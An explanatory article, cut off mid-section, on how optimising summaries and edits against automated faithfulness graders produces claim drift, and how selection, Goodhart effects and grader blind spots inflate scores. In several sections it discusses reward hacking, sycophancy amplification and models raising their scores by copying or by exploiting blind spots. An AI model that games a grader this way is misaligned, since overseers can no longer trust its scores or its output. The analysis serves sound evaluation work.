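# How optimising text against an automated faithfulness grader can alter its claims, and how sampling and human audits detect it

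## What is a faithfulness grader, and how is text optimised against one?

A faithfulness grader is an automated system that scores how well a text keeps to its source, meaning the text or evidence it is supposed to preserve. The graded text might be a summary of a news article, a search assistant's answer based on web pages, or a copy-edit of an encyclopedia entry. The grader usually outputs a number or a yes/no verdict, which developers use to decide which texts to publish, rank first or train the next model on.

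Faithfulness graders exist because checking by hand is slow and older automatic measures judge faithfulness poorly. Measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tabulates how well several such measures track human judgements of faithfulness in news summaries. The correlations range from 0.10 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They are so low because two summaries can share nearly all their words and still contradict each other, as when one says the regulator approved a vaccine and the other says the regulator rejected it.

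### Support and equivalence

A claim is something a text asserts. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a more precise unit, the standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time it refers to. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, because the reader doesn't know who "he" is. The sentence can be checked only once the reader knows that "he" is George Harrison and that the time is the release of his first solo album.

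A source supports a new text if everything the text says follows from the source, though the source may say more. Rashkin and colleagues test this by putting "According to P" in front of a sentence, where P is the source passage, and asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. The reader may have to make an inference. For example, a passage that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even though it doesn't state his age. The test doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence passes if it follows from a mistaken source, and a true one fails if the source doesn't address it.

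The same idea has an older name in computational linguistics, textual entailment. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, explain that a text T entails a hypothesis H if a person who reads and trusts T would infer that H is most likely true. In logical notation this is

$$(\phi_T \wedge B) \models \phi_H$$

where $\phi_T$ and $\phi_H$ are the logical forms of the two texts and $B$ is the background knowledge that all speakers share. Equivalence adds the reverse condition, $(\phi_H \wedge B) \models \phi_T$. The new text and the source then make the same claims, with the same strength and scope.

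An example from the survey shows how much weaker support is than equivalence. A human editor compressed "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend the hearing on Friday, he said" to "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend." The short version is fully supported because everything in it follows from the original, but it is not equivalent because a reader couldn't recover the hearing, the day or the speaker from it. The definition of support sets no limit on omission, so a text that leaves out nine tenths of its source can still get a perfect mark.

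The compressed version drops "he said", so it asserts what the original only reports a man saying about Mother Catherine. This counts as entailment only because the definition assumes a reader who trusts the source, and such a reader believes the man. Equivalence is also approximate. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that paraphrases, as researchers use the word, convey "almost" the same information, and that the field usually ignores fine distinctions.

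Evaluators who care about omissions therefore measure them separately. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), which tests systems that turn structured data into prose, has graders score faithfulness and coverage separately. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) uses an automatic support score for summaries of clinical trials and has a human annotator assess the coverage of outcomes.

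### An invented example

The following pair is invented, and the drug does not exist.

Source: "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug was associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported."

Edit: "The drug reduces relapses in adults."

The edit looks like ordinary tightening. It cuts seventeen words to six, adds no new name or number, and stays on topic. But it changes quite a lot:

| In the source | In the edit | What changed |
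|---|---|---|
| "In a 2019 trial" | nothing | The date is gone, and so is the fact that the evidence is a single trial |
| "of 212 adults" | "in adults" | A finding about 212 people is now a statement about adults in general |
| "was associated with" | "reduces" | A correlation is now a cause |
| past tense | present tense | A result observed once is now a standing property of the drug |
| "its maker reported" | nothing | A report by an interested party is now the writer's own assertion |

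Changes like these are called claim drift, which is a shift in what a text asserts relative to its source, including shifts of certainty, scope, attribution or emphasis. Some of them, such as deleting "2019", would on their own leave the sentence supported by the source, because it would only say less. But changing "was associated with" to "reduces" makes the sentence assert more than the source does. "Was associated with" is a hedge here, meaning a phrase that limits certainty, and removing a hedge both shortens a text and strengthens its claim.

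Under the "According to P" test, a careful reader should judge the edit unsupported, because the source does not say that the drug reduces anything. A less careful reader, asked whether the edit is "most likely" true given a source they trust, could easily say yes. A grader trained on human labels may have learned from either kind of reader.

### How graders reach a score

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) sorts current graders into entailment models, question-answering checks, specialised fine-tuned models and prompted language models. Some graders still use embedding similarity, an older method that needs less compute.

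Entailment models are classifiers that read a premise and a hypothesis and output probabilities for three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. Most graders of this kind keep only the entailment probability. Because the standard training data consists of sentence pairs, a long source has to be broken up. One scheme that Li and colleagues describe compares every sentence of the new text with every sentence of the source, keeps the best match for each, and averages:

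$$\text{score}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{s_y \in y} \max_{s_x \in x} N(s_x, s_y)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y$ the new text, $|y|$ its number of sentences, and $N$ the entailment probability. The sum runs over the new text only, so the formula does not penalise leaving out a source sentence. Williams uses a simpler method, with the whole trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as the hypothesis. It reports several figures, including the share of sentences whose entailment probability exceeds 0.5. By that measure, the one-sentence drug edit would count as entirely faithful at 0.51 and entirely unfaithful at 0.49.

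In a question-answering check, software picks out key phrases from the new text, and a model writes a question that each phrase answers. Another model then answers the questions from the source, and the score reflects how well the two sets of answers match. For the drug edit, the phrase "relapses" might yield the question "What does the drug reduce?" The source gives the same answer, but the causal claim is now in the wording of the question, which the grader doesn't check. QuestEval, one grader of this type, also writes questions from the source and answers them from the new text. A question such as "Who reported the result?" would then have no answer in the edit, and the omission would lower the score.

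Fine-tuned graders learn to judge faithfulness directly from pairs of source and claim. MiniCheck is a general language model, Flan-T5, trained further on a synthetic dataset built for the purpose. AlignScore trains a smaller model on a range of related tasks, then splits long texts into pieces and aggregates the scores. The errors a grader can catch depend heavily on its training pairs. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier grader named FactCC learned from examples in which a program had swapped, deleted or inserted names, pronouns and numbers. Those examples prepare a grader well to catch a wrong figure, but presumably less well to catch a lost hedge. Other fine-tuned models aim to measure equivalence, meaning whether two sentences say the same thing. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) describes one of these, MeaningBERT, which was trained to rate how much of one sentence's meaning another preserves.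 Its developers also checked that it handles identical sentences and unrelated ones, obvious cases that many automatic measures get wrong.

Prompted language models are general-purpose models given written instructions to compare two texts. The instructions set the standard, and they vary a great deal. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), the prompt tells the model to act as a "strict semantic equivalence checker", and two different models check 900 sampled statements for omissions and distortions. The checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) is more forgiving and accepts a moderate strengthening or softening of the source's hedges if the direction stays the same. The drug edit should fail under the strict prompt, but its change of verb is arguably acceptable under the checklist. *BALAR* (2026) has a model test entailment in both directions, but still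 passes an answer when entailment holds one way and the other direction is neutral. According to the paper, answers with this pattern often leave out minor details. Prompted graders may also rely on the model's prior knowledge of a subject instead of the source.

Embedding similarity converts each text into a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. BERTScore does this word by word, and other methods do it sentence by sentence. Texts about the same thing get similar numbers even when they make different claims about it. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that rewrites emotionally charged text at two settings. Average similarity to the original was nearly the same at both, at 0.846 and 0.827. But an entailment model run on the same rewrites labelled 95.1% of pairs as entailment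 at one setting and only 27.8% at the other, where it labelled 68.6% neutral because the rewrites contained supplementary text.

A "same meaning" verdict from any lenient grader means little when the two texts are nearly identical. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewords text without changing its meaning, therefore pairs its prompted grader with a measure of how much the wording changed.

### Four ways a score steers text

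The simplest way to use a grader's scores is in an accept-or-reject filter. The operator sets a threshold, publishes every edit that meets it, and discards the rest or sends them to a person. If the drug edit passed, the operator would publish it without further review.

Best-of-n ranking selects more strongly for high scores than filtering does. A model produces n candidate texts, the grader scores them all, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues describe an early form that uses an entailment score to rerank a model's candidate summaries. A filter accepts any text that clears its threshold, even barely, whereas best-of-n always keeps the highest-scoring text, even if it ranks first only because the grader mistakenly scored it too high.

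Repeated revision uses the grader's output as feedback. A model drafts a text, the grader flags sentences or returns a low score, and the model rewrites until the text passes or the loop reaches a set limit. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) reports that a repair procedure named "catch-n-repair" raises faithfulness scores over plain generation with either of two prompted graders. A flag may disappear because the model corrected the sentence, deleted it, or found a wording that the grader does not penalise, and the loop cannot distinguish between these cases.

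Training changes the model that writes the text. In Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the reward for an answer is the share of its sentences that a grader finds supported:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(y_s, P) \geq \kappa]$$

Here $y_s$ is one of the answer's $n$ sentences (not the $n$ in best-of-n), $P$ is the set of source passages, $g$ is the grader's probability of support, and $\kappa$ is the threshold. The model writes eight answers to each question. The GRPO algorithm then compares each answer's reward with its group's average and adjusts the model to make better-than-average answers more likely. An alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple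 Imperfect Metrics*, build such pairs without human labels. They score two similar summaries of the same document with an entailment grader and an embedding grader, and keep the pair only if both graders prefer the same summary. Their method therefore uses a filter inside a training procedure, and real systems often combine the routes in this way.

Of the four methods, only training requires access to the writing model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, or a provider willing to update them on request. Filtering, ranking and revision work with any model that returns text, including one available only through a paid interface. None of the four needs access to the grader's internals, because its scores are enough. Training also changes what the model writes when no grader is used, whereas a filter affects only the texts that pass through it.

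### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. It comes from British monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him whether incomes and interest rates predicted the public's demand for money. According to Goodhart's *Whither Now?* (1997), the 1970 results suggested a quite stable relation. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone should keep the money supply in check.

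The controls ended in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, which grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back, which added to the money statistic and nothing else. The relation held for narrow money, which the Bank was not using as its main guide. Goodhart noticed that abroad, too, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator.

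In what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference paper, Charles Goodhart wrote that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". McIntyre (2000) credits Marilyn Strathern with the shorter and more general restatement, published in 1997 in an article on the auditing of British universities. The law is a generalisation from cases, and "collapse" is stronger than the argument requires, because people who still rely on a regularity can be badly harmed even if it only weakens.

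Texts that score higher on a faithfulness grader tend to be more faithful. Researchers usually establish this by comparing scores with human labels on texts that nobody had selected for their scores. Filtering, ranking, revision and training replace those texts with ones that exist, or survive, because they scored well. Goodhart distortion is the growing gap between the score and the quality it stands for when texts are optimised this way. For example, as Pham and colleagues point out, a sentence copied word for word from the source is almost automatically supported, so a model can raise its faithfulness score by copying more, without making the sentences it writes itself any more reliable.

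## Why does selecting for a high score make the score less trustworthy?

Every grader passes some edits that alter a claim and rejects some that don't. How much harm these mistakes do depends on how the operator uses the scores. Using the grader as a filter lets through a fairly steady share of bad edits, but keeping the highest-scoring of many candidates can make a rare mistake the usual outcome.

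### Filtering and retrying

Suppose a model edits 1,000 passages and 100 of the edits alter a claim. The grader rejects 80 of those 100 and 45 (5%) of the 900 sound edits. That leaves 875 passed edits, of which 20 alter a claim. The escape rate, the share of passed edits that alter a claim, is 20/875, or about 2.3%. The filter is useful, since 10% of the edits altered a claim before filtering.

The escape rate depends on the writing model as well as the grader. If the same grader filtered edits from a weaker model that altered a claim in half its edits, the escape rate would be about 17%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to derive the same relation for a checker of mathematical solutions, showing that a larger share of passed solutions are wrong when the model is less capable. An operator who switches to another writing model therefore can't assume the escape rate will stay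 the same.

The operator might also have the model try again on the 125 rejected passages until something passes. If every attempt has the same odds as the first, the escape rate stays at 2.3%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability that up to N attempts end in a sound, accepted text:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that one attempt passes (0.875 in the example) and $a$ is the chance that it both passes and is sound (0.855). The bracket is the chance that at least one of the N attempts passes, which rises from 87.5% with one attempt to 98.4% with two. The fraction $a/s$, the share of passed edits that are sound, is 97.7% however many attempts the operator allows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes more generally that a checker's false passes cap the accuracy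 that retrying can reach, no matter how much computing is used.

But real passages vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Using the success rate measured for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

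The same unevenness would raise the overall escape rate in the editing example. Suppose the model alters a claim in 5% of its attempts at 900 easy passages and in 55% of its attempts at 100 hard ones. The average is still 10%, and the escape rate in the first round is still 2.3%. But the hard passages fail more often, so they make up a much larger share of the second round. About 8% of the edits that pass only on a retry alter a claim, which brings the overall escape rate to 3.0%.

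Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in computer programs. They filtered programs with the basic tests of the HumanEval coding benchmark and judged correctness with a much larger set of hidden tests. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and more gently for the Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computing was treated as free. If editing behaves the same way, an edit that passed on its sixth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on its first.

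### The optimiser's curse

With best-of-n, even a grader whose errors are pure chance gives the winner too high a score on average. Suppose that

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error}$$

where quality and error vary independently between candidates, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Zero is then the quality of an average edit. The best of 16 candidates will score about 2.5 on average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25.

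The arithmetic is short. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, and 1.77 × 1.41 is about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. With both means at zero, it reduces to

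$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where $Q$ is quality, $E$ is error and $S$ is the score. The best of 4 candidates scores about 1.5 and is worth about 0.7, and the best of 64 scores 3.3 and is worth 1.7. So the gap between score and quality grows with n, but the quality grows too. Under these assumptions the operator is right to pick the top scorer, and wrong only to believe its score.

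This effect is called the optimiser's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper is about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and chooses the highest. If three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate still averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested.

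Competing edits of the same passage are often very similar, which makes the problem worse. If the variance in quality is only a quarter of the variance in the grader's error, the top-scoring edit of 16 scores about 2.0 above average, but its quality is only about 0.4 above average, measured in standard deviations of the error. Overall accuracy figures can hide this. Iyengar examined a model that scores software patches. It ranked a good patch above a bad one 79% of the time when patches from all tasks were pooled, but 75% of the time when the patches were for the same task, which is the comparison best-of-n relies on.

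The statistical remedy is to move each score towards the average, which in the first example means moving it halfway. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this sort of adjustment. The adjustment corrects the score the operator reports, but if every score is equally noisy, it doesn't change which edit scores highest, because moving every score halfway to the average keeps them in the same order.

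### Blind spots

Independent noise in the grader's scores favours edits that preserve a text's claims and edits that change them equally, but a blind spot, a kind of claim drift that the grader fails to penalise, favours the edits that change them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute blind spots to compression. A grader reduces a text to one number, so two texts that differ in ways a reader cares about can get the same score.

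Suppose that 2% of candidates contain a drift that the grader scores above every sound edit. Best-of-n then picks a drifted edit whenever the n candidates include at least one, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

The chance of publishing a drifted edit is 2% with one candidate, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. It passes 50% at 35 candidates, although the writing model produces a drifted edit only 2% of the time. An ordinary validation could easily miss the problem, because only 20 of 1,000 edits taken without selection would contain the drift. A grader that misjudged those 20 but ranked the other 980 perfectly would still look very accurate.

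The assumption that the drift beats every sound edit is extreme. If the drifted 2% instead tied for the top score with another 18% of candidates that are sound, and the operator broke ties at random, the share of drifted winners would rise from 2% and level off at about 10%. Iyengar proves the general rule that, as n grows, the share of sound winners approaches the share of sound texts in the highest band of scores. For a filter, the relevant figure is the average over everything that passes.

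Whether it is better to pick the highest-scoring answer or rely on accept-or-reject verdicts depends on the grader and the task. Iyengar compares the two methods on two sets of questions, using Weaver, a score that combines many graders. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for methods based on accept-or-reject verdicts from language models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when relying on a single verdict.

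### When selection amplifies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait that a text can have, including claim drift. Optimisation makes a trait more common if the reward favours it among the model's ordinary outputs, and less common if the reward disfavours it. For best-of-N the change in the trait's frequency is exactly

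$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $g$ is 1 if a text has the trait and 0 if not, and $U$ is the text's rank among the model's ordinary outputs. A rank of 0.99 means that the text scores at least as high as 99% of them. The covariance is positive when texts with the trait have a higher average value of $U^{N-1}$ than texts without it. With N at 16, a text at rank 0.99 has a weight of 0.86, while one at the median has a weight of 0.00003. So the result depends almost entirely on which texts get the very highest scores. For the 2% blind spot, the formula gives the same rise to 28%.

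Since the weights change with N, the direction of the effect can change too. In the filtering example, 10% of edits alter a claim. Suppose the grader scores four fifths of these below every sound edit and the remaining fifth above every sound edit.

| Candidates per passage | Share of winners that alter a claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 11.4% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |

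A pilot with two candidates per passage would show the grader cutting the error rate by more than half. An operator who moved to 16 candidates because of this result would end up with nearly three times the original error rate. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about training, where rare outputs with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect.

The researchers also tested the prediction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models, which score answers to predict human preferences, gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then ran ordinary best-of-N on all the questions. As N grew, agreement with the mistake rose on the questions where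 endorsing replies had the higher average and fell on the rest. The percentages are specific to sycophancy, but the test supports checking for drift in the same way, by labelling some ordinary edits and comparing the scores of those that drifted with the scores of those that did not.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure can diverge from a goal into four kinds.

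Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so a winning edit's score is usually higher than its faithfulness warrants. This effect is called regressional Goodhart or the optimiser's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable.

In extremal Goodhart, selection favours texts in a range where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, short edits may usually be faithful because they add little, and a grader trained on ordinary edits could learn to reward brevity. With hundreds of candidates, the shortest ones score highest, and some of them are short because they have lost a date, a speaker or a hedge. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this kind as harder to foresee than the first, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

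Causal Goodhart comes from changing the text instead of choosing among texts. Careful editors tend to reuse the source's wording, so shared wording may be a fair sign of faithfulness. But if a revision loop responds to a low score by pasting phrases from the source into the flagged sentence, shared wording increases while the claim can stay just as wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything.

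Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. A drug company's press office that knew which grader a reference site used could write many versions of an edit and submit only those that flattered the drug and passed. Incentives can also lead people to game a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly apocryphal, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. Freelance editors who earn a fee for each accepted edit have a similar reason to learn what passes the grader.

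These kinds often occur together, and several can involve the same blind spot in the grader. Ranking can select texts with errors the grader misses, a revision loop can introduce such errors, and an interested party can introduce them deliberately.

### How far selection can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, as a substitute for people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained other reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against the trained models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the trained models' scores kept rising.

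For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the selected texts differ from what the model ordinarily writes. At n = 16 it is about 1.8. The parameter $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the grader's errors offset that improvement. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the distortion, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

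Normally distributed independent noise can't explain the fall, since with such noise quality would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. When they trained the writing model with reinforcement learning instead, quality followed a different curve but also rose and then fell. The gold model is itself a reward model, which is a weakness of the design. If it shares errors with the models trained on its judgements, the experiment can't detect them, and people might judge the optimised answers more harshly than the gold model did.

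### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train a model against a score usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, to try to keep its output within the range where the score is reliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and did not measurably improve quality at a given KL divergence.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its output is no better than before.

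When the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score with almost no KL penalty by very rarely writing a text with an enormous score. If it writes a text with a score of one million once in every million attempts, its average score goes up by 1. The KL penalty is roughly $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$, where $\alpha$ is the new frequency of such texts and $q$ is their frequency in the original model. With heavy-tailed errors, the original model might already produce such a text once in a billion attempts, and the penalty is then about 0.000007. With errors whose tail shrinks like $e^{-x}$, the original frequency would be around $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the penalty would be about 1, which is large enough to matter.

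Filters with a rising threshold have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the output that passes falls back to that of unselected output. In a similar model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows a worse outcome, in which the highest scores correlate negatively with quality when the error has a heavier power-law tail than quality.

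It is unclear how often real graders have such errors. Kwa and colleagues found scores consistent with light tails in two open reward models, and a deliberate search for extreme inputs produced only modest gains. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. Many faithfulness graders output a probability or a share of supported sentences, which can't exceed 1, so the strict form of the failure can't occur with them. But a bounded grader can still have blind spots, and a drifted edit that scores 0.99 will be selected over sound edits that score 0.98.

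### When selection is harmless

Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But they say that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. A blind spot violates it, because the error occurs only when the text contains the drift. Best-of-n needs nearly all the edits in the top score band to be sound, and a good average over all edits doesn't guarantee that.

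A writing model that almost never alters claims is also fairly safe to optimise. In the training formula of Shapira and colleagues, the shift in a trait is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the original model shows the trait, so the shift is small when $p$ is close to zero. Very strong selection can still favour rare cases. For example, if a drift occurs once in 1,000 candidates and outscores every sound edit, it will be selected about 6% of the time when the best of 64 candidates is chosen.

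Even when selection only improves the text, the winner's score is inflated. The operator can get an unbiased score from a held-out grader, one that played no part in selecting or training the text. In the noise example, a second grader with independent errors would give the best of 16 an average score of 1.25, which matches its true average quality. If the second grader shared the first one's blind spot, its score would be inflated too.

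## Which changes of meaning do graders miss or reward?

A grader that catches one form of claim drift may miss another. The table shows eight changes, each made separately to the invented source sentence "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug was associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported." Most of them would look like routine copy-editing to someone who hadn't seen the source.

| Change | Edited sentence | Does the source support it? |
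|---|---|---|
| Certainty raised | "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug was clearly associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported." | No |
| Hedge added | "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug may have been associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported." | Yes |
| Scope widened | "The drug is associated with fewer relapses in adults, its maker reported." | No |
| Attribution lost | "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug was associated with fewer relapses." | Only for a reader who takes the maker's word |
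| Association turned into cause | "In a 2019 trial of 212 adults, the drug reduced relapses, its maker reported." | No |
| Number altered | "In a 2019 trial of 221 adults, the drug was associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported." | No |
| Detail omitted | "In a 2019 trial, the drug was associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported." | Yes |
| Words reordered | "In a trial of 212 adults, the drug was associated with fewer relapses, its maker reported in 2019." | No, because 2019 now dates the report instead of the trial |

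The table has no separate row for dropped hedges because the only hedge here is "was associated with", and dropping it turns a claim of association into a claim of causation.

Even a perfect support grader would accept the added hedge and the omission, and it might accept the lost attribution too. Catching these changes requires the reverse check used for equivalence, which tests whether the edited text supports the source. But an entailment model's reverse check returns "neutral" both for an edit that drops "its maker reported" and for one that drops a harmless aside, so an operator who accepts neutral results accepts both. QuestEval can expose the lost attribution if one of the questions it generates from the source covers that phrase.

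Question answering should also work well for altered numbers and dates. For example, the answer to "How many adults were in the trial?" is 212 in the source and 221 in the edit. Embedding similarity is a poor choice for these changes because swapping two digits barely changes what the sentence is about.

Entailment models and prompted language models are the best candidates for detecting raised certainty, wider scope and invented causes, because they compare whole statements. Question answering is less suitable, because the questions may never cover a word like "clearly". But these edits keep nearly all of the source's wording, so a grader that has learned to treat shared wording as a sign of support will score them highly.

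A grader that scores each sentence separately can't detect a change of meaning caused by reordering sentences. The averaging formula for entailment models, for example, gives the same result whatever the order of the new text's sentences. Suppose a source reports that relapses fell at a clinic and, several paragraphs later, that the clinic had adopted a drug that year. An edit that mentions the adoption first and the fall straight after it implies that the drug caused the fall, even though each sentence still has a perfect match in the source.

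### Errors that older graders catch and miss

To measure which errors a grader misses, researchers need pairs of texts that differ by a single error. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) contains 889 such pairs. Crowd workers took summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and introduced one error into each, with as small an edit as possible. For 693 pairs the researchers prescribed the kind of error, and for the other 196 the workers chose freely. Twelve automatic measures then scored both versions against the article. A measure succeeded if it gave the faulty version the lower score. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

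The table gives the success rates of four of the measures on the prescribed errors. "From the article" means the error uses information found elsewhere in the article, and "invented" means it doesn't.

| Error | QAFactEval (question answering) | SummaC (entailment) | FactCC (fine-tuned) | BERTScore (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action, from the article | 79.3% | 61.2% | 49.1% | 81.0% |
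| Wrong action, invented | 86.8% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 88.2% |
| Wrong person, thing or quantity, from the article | 91.4% | 75.8% | 61.7% | 80.5% |
| Wrong person, thing or quantity, invented | 90.4% | 79.1% | 59.1% | 88.7% |
| Wrong time or place, from the article | 81.7% | 74.4% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| Wrong time or place, invented | 85.9% | 73.1% | 59.0% | 79.5% |
| Wrong pronoun or reference | 70.4% | 46.9% | 65.3% | 82.7% |

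On average, all twelve measures did worse on prescribed errors that came from the article than on invented ones. In one pair with an error from the article, the worker changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million. The article mentioned 250 kilograms of cocaine, so a grader that looks for matching words will find "250" in the source. Moving "2019" from the trial to the report in the drug sentence is the same kind of error.

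FactCC succeeded on only about 60% of errors involving wrong people and quantities, even though its training on swapped names and numbers should have prepared it for them. Training a grader on a kind of error evidently doesn't guarantee that it will catch that error when a person writes it.

Some of the freely chosen errors were subtle. One article described an elevator that several businesses used, and a worker changed "communal elevator shaft" to "private elevator shaft". Only four of the twelve measures scored the original higher than this version, compared with nine when another worker changed the shaft to a staircase. The closest example to a change of certainty comes from a football story that said a player had signed a new deal. A worker changed this to say that he was considering the deal, and eight of the twelve measures scored the faulty version lower.

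A measure can be good at ranking pairs of summaries but poor at filtering them. BARTScore, which estimates how probable a summary is given the article, had the best success rate on the prescribed errors, at 91.9%. But when Ma and colleagues compared faithful and faulty summaries across all the articles, the faithful one scored higher only about 60% of the time. The scores vary so much from article to article that no single threshold separates good summaries from bad. Such a grader might choose well between two edits of the same passage but be nearly useless for deciding which edits to publish. The best measure on the comparison across articles, QAFactEval, reached 71.5%.

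All twelve measures date from 2022 or earlier, and none is a prompted language model. BUMP also has no category for hedges, attribution or omission, so it doesn't measure how well graders handle most of the changes to the drug sentence.

### Corrections, rewordings and padding

A useful grader should raise its score when someone corrects an error and leave it unchanged when someone only rewords a sentence. Ramprasad and Wallace tested six graders on both kinds of edit: QuestEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck, SummaC-Conv (an entailment grader), UniEval (a fine-tuned model) and GPT-4o-mini (a prompted language model).

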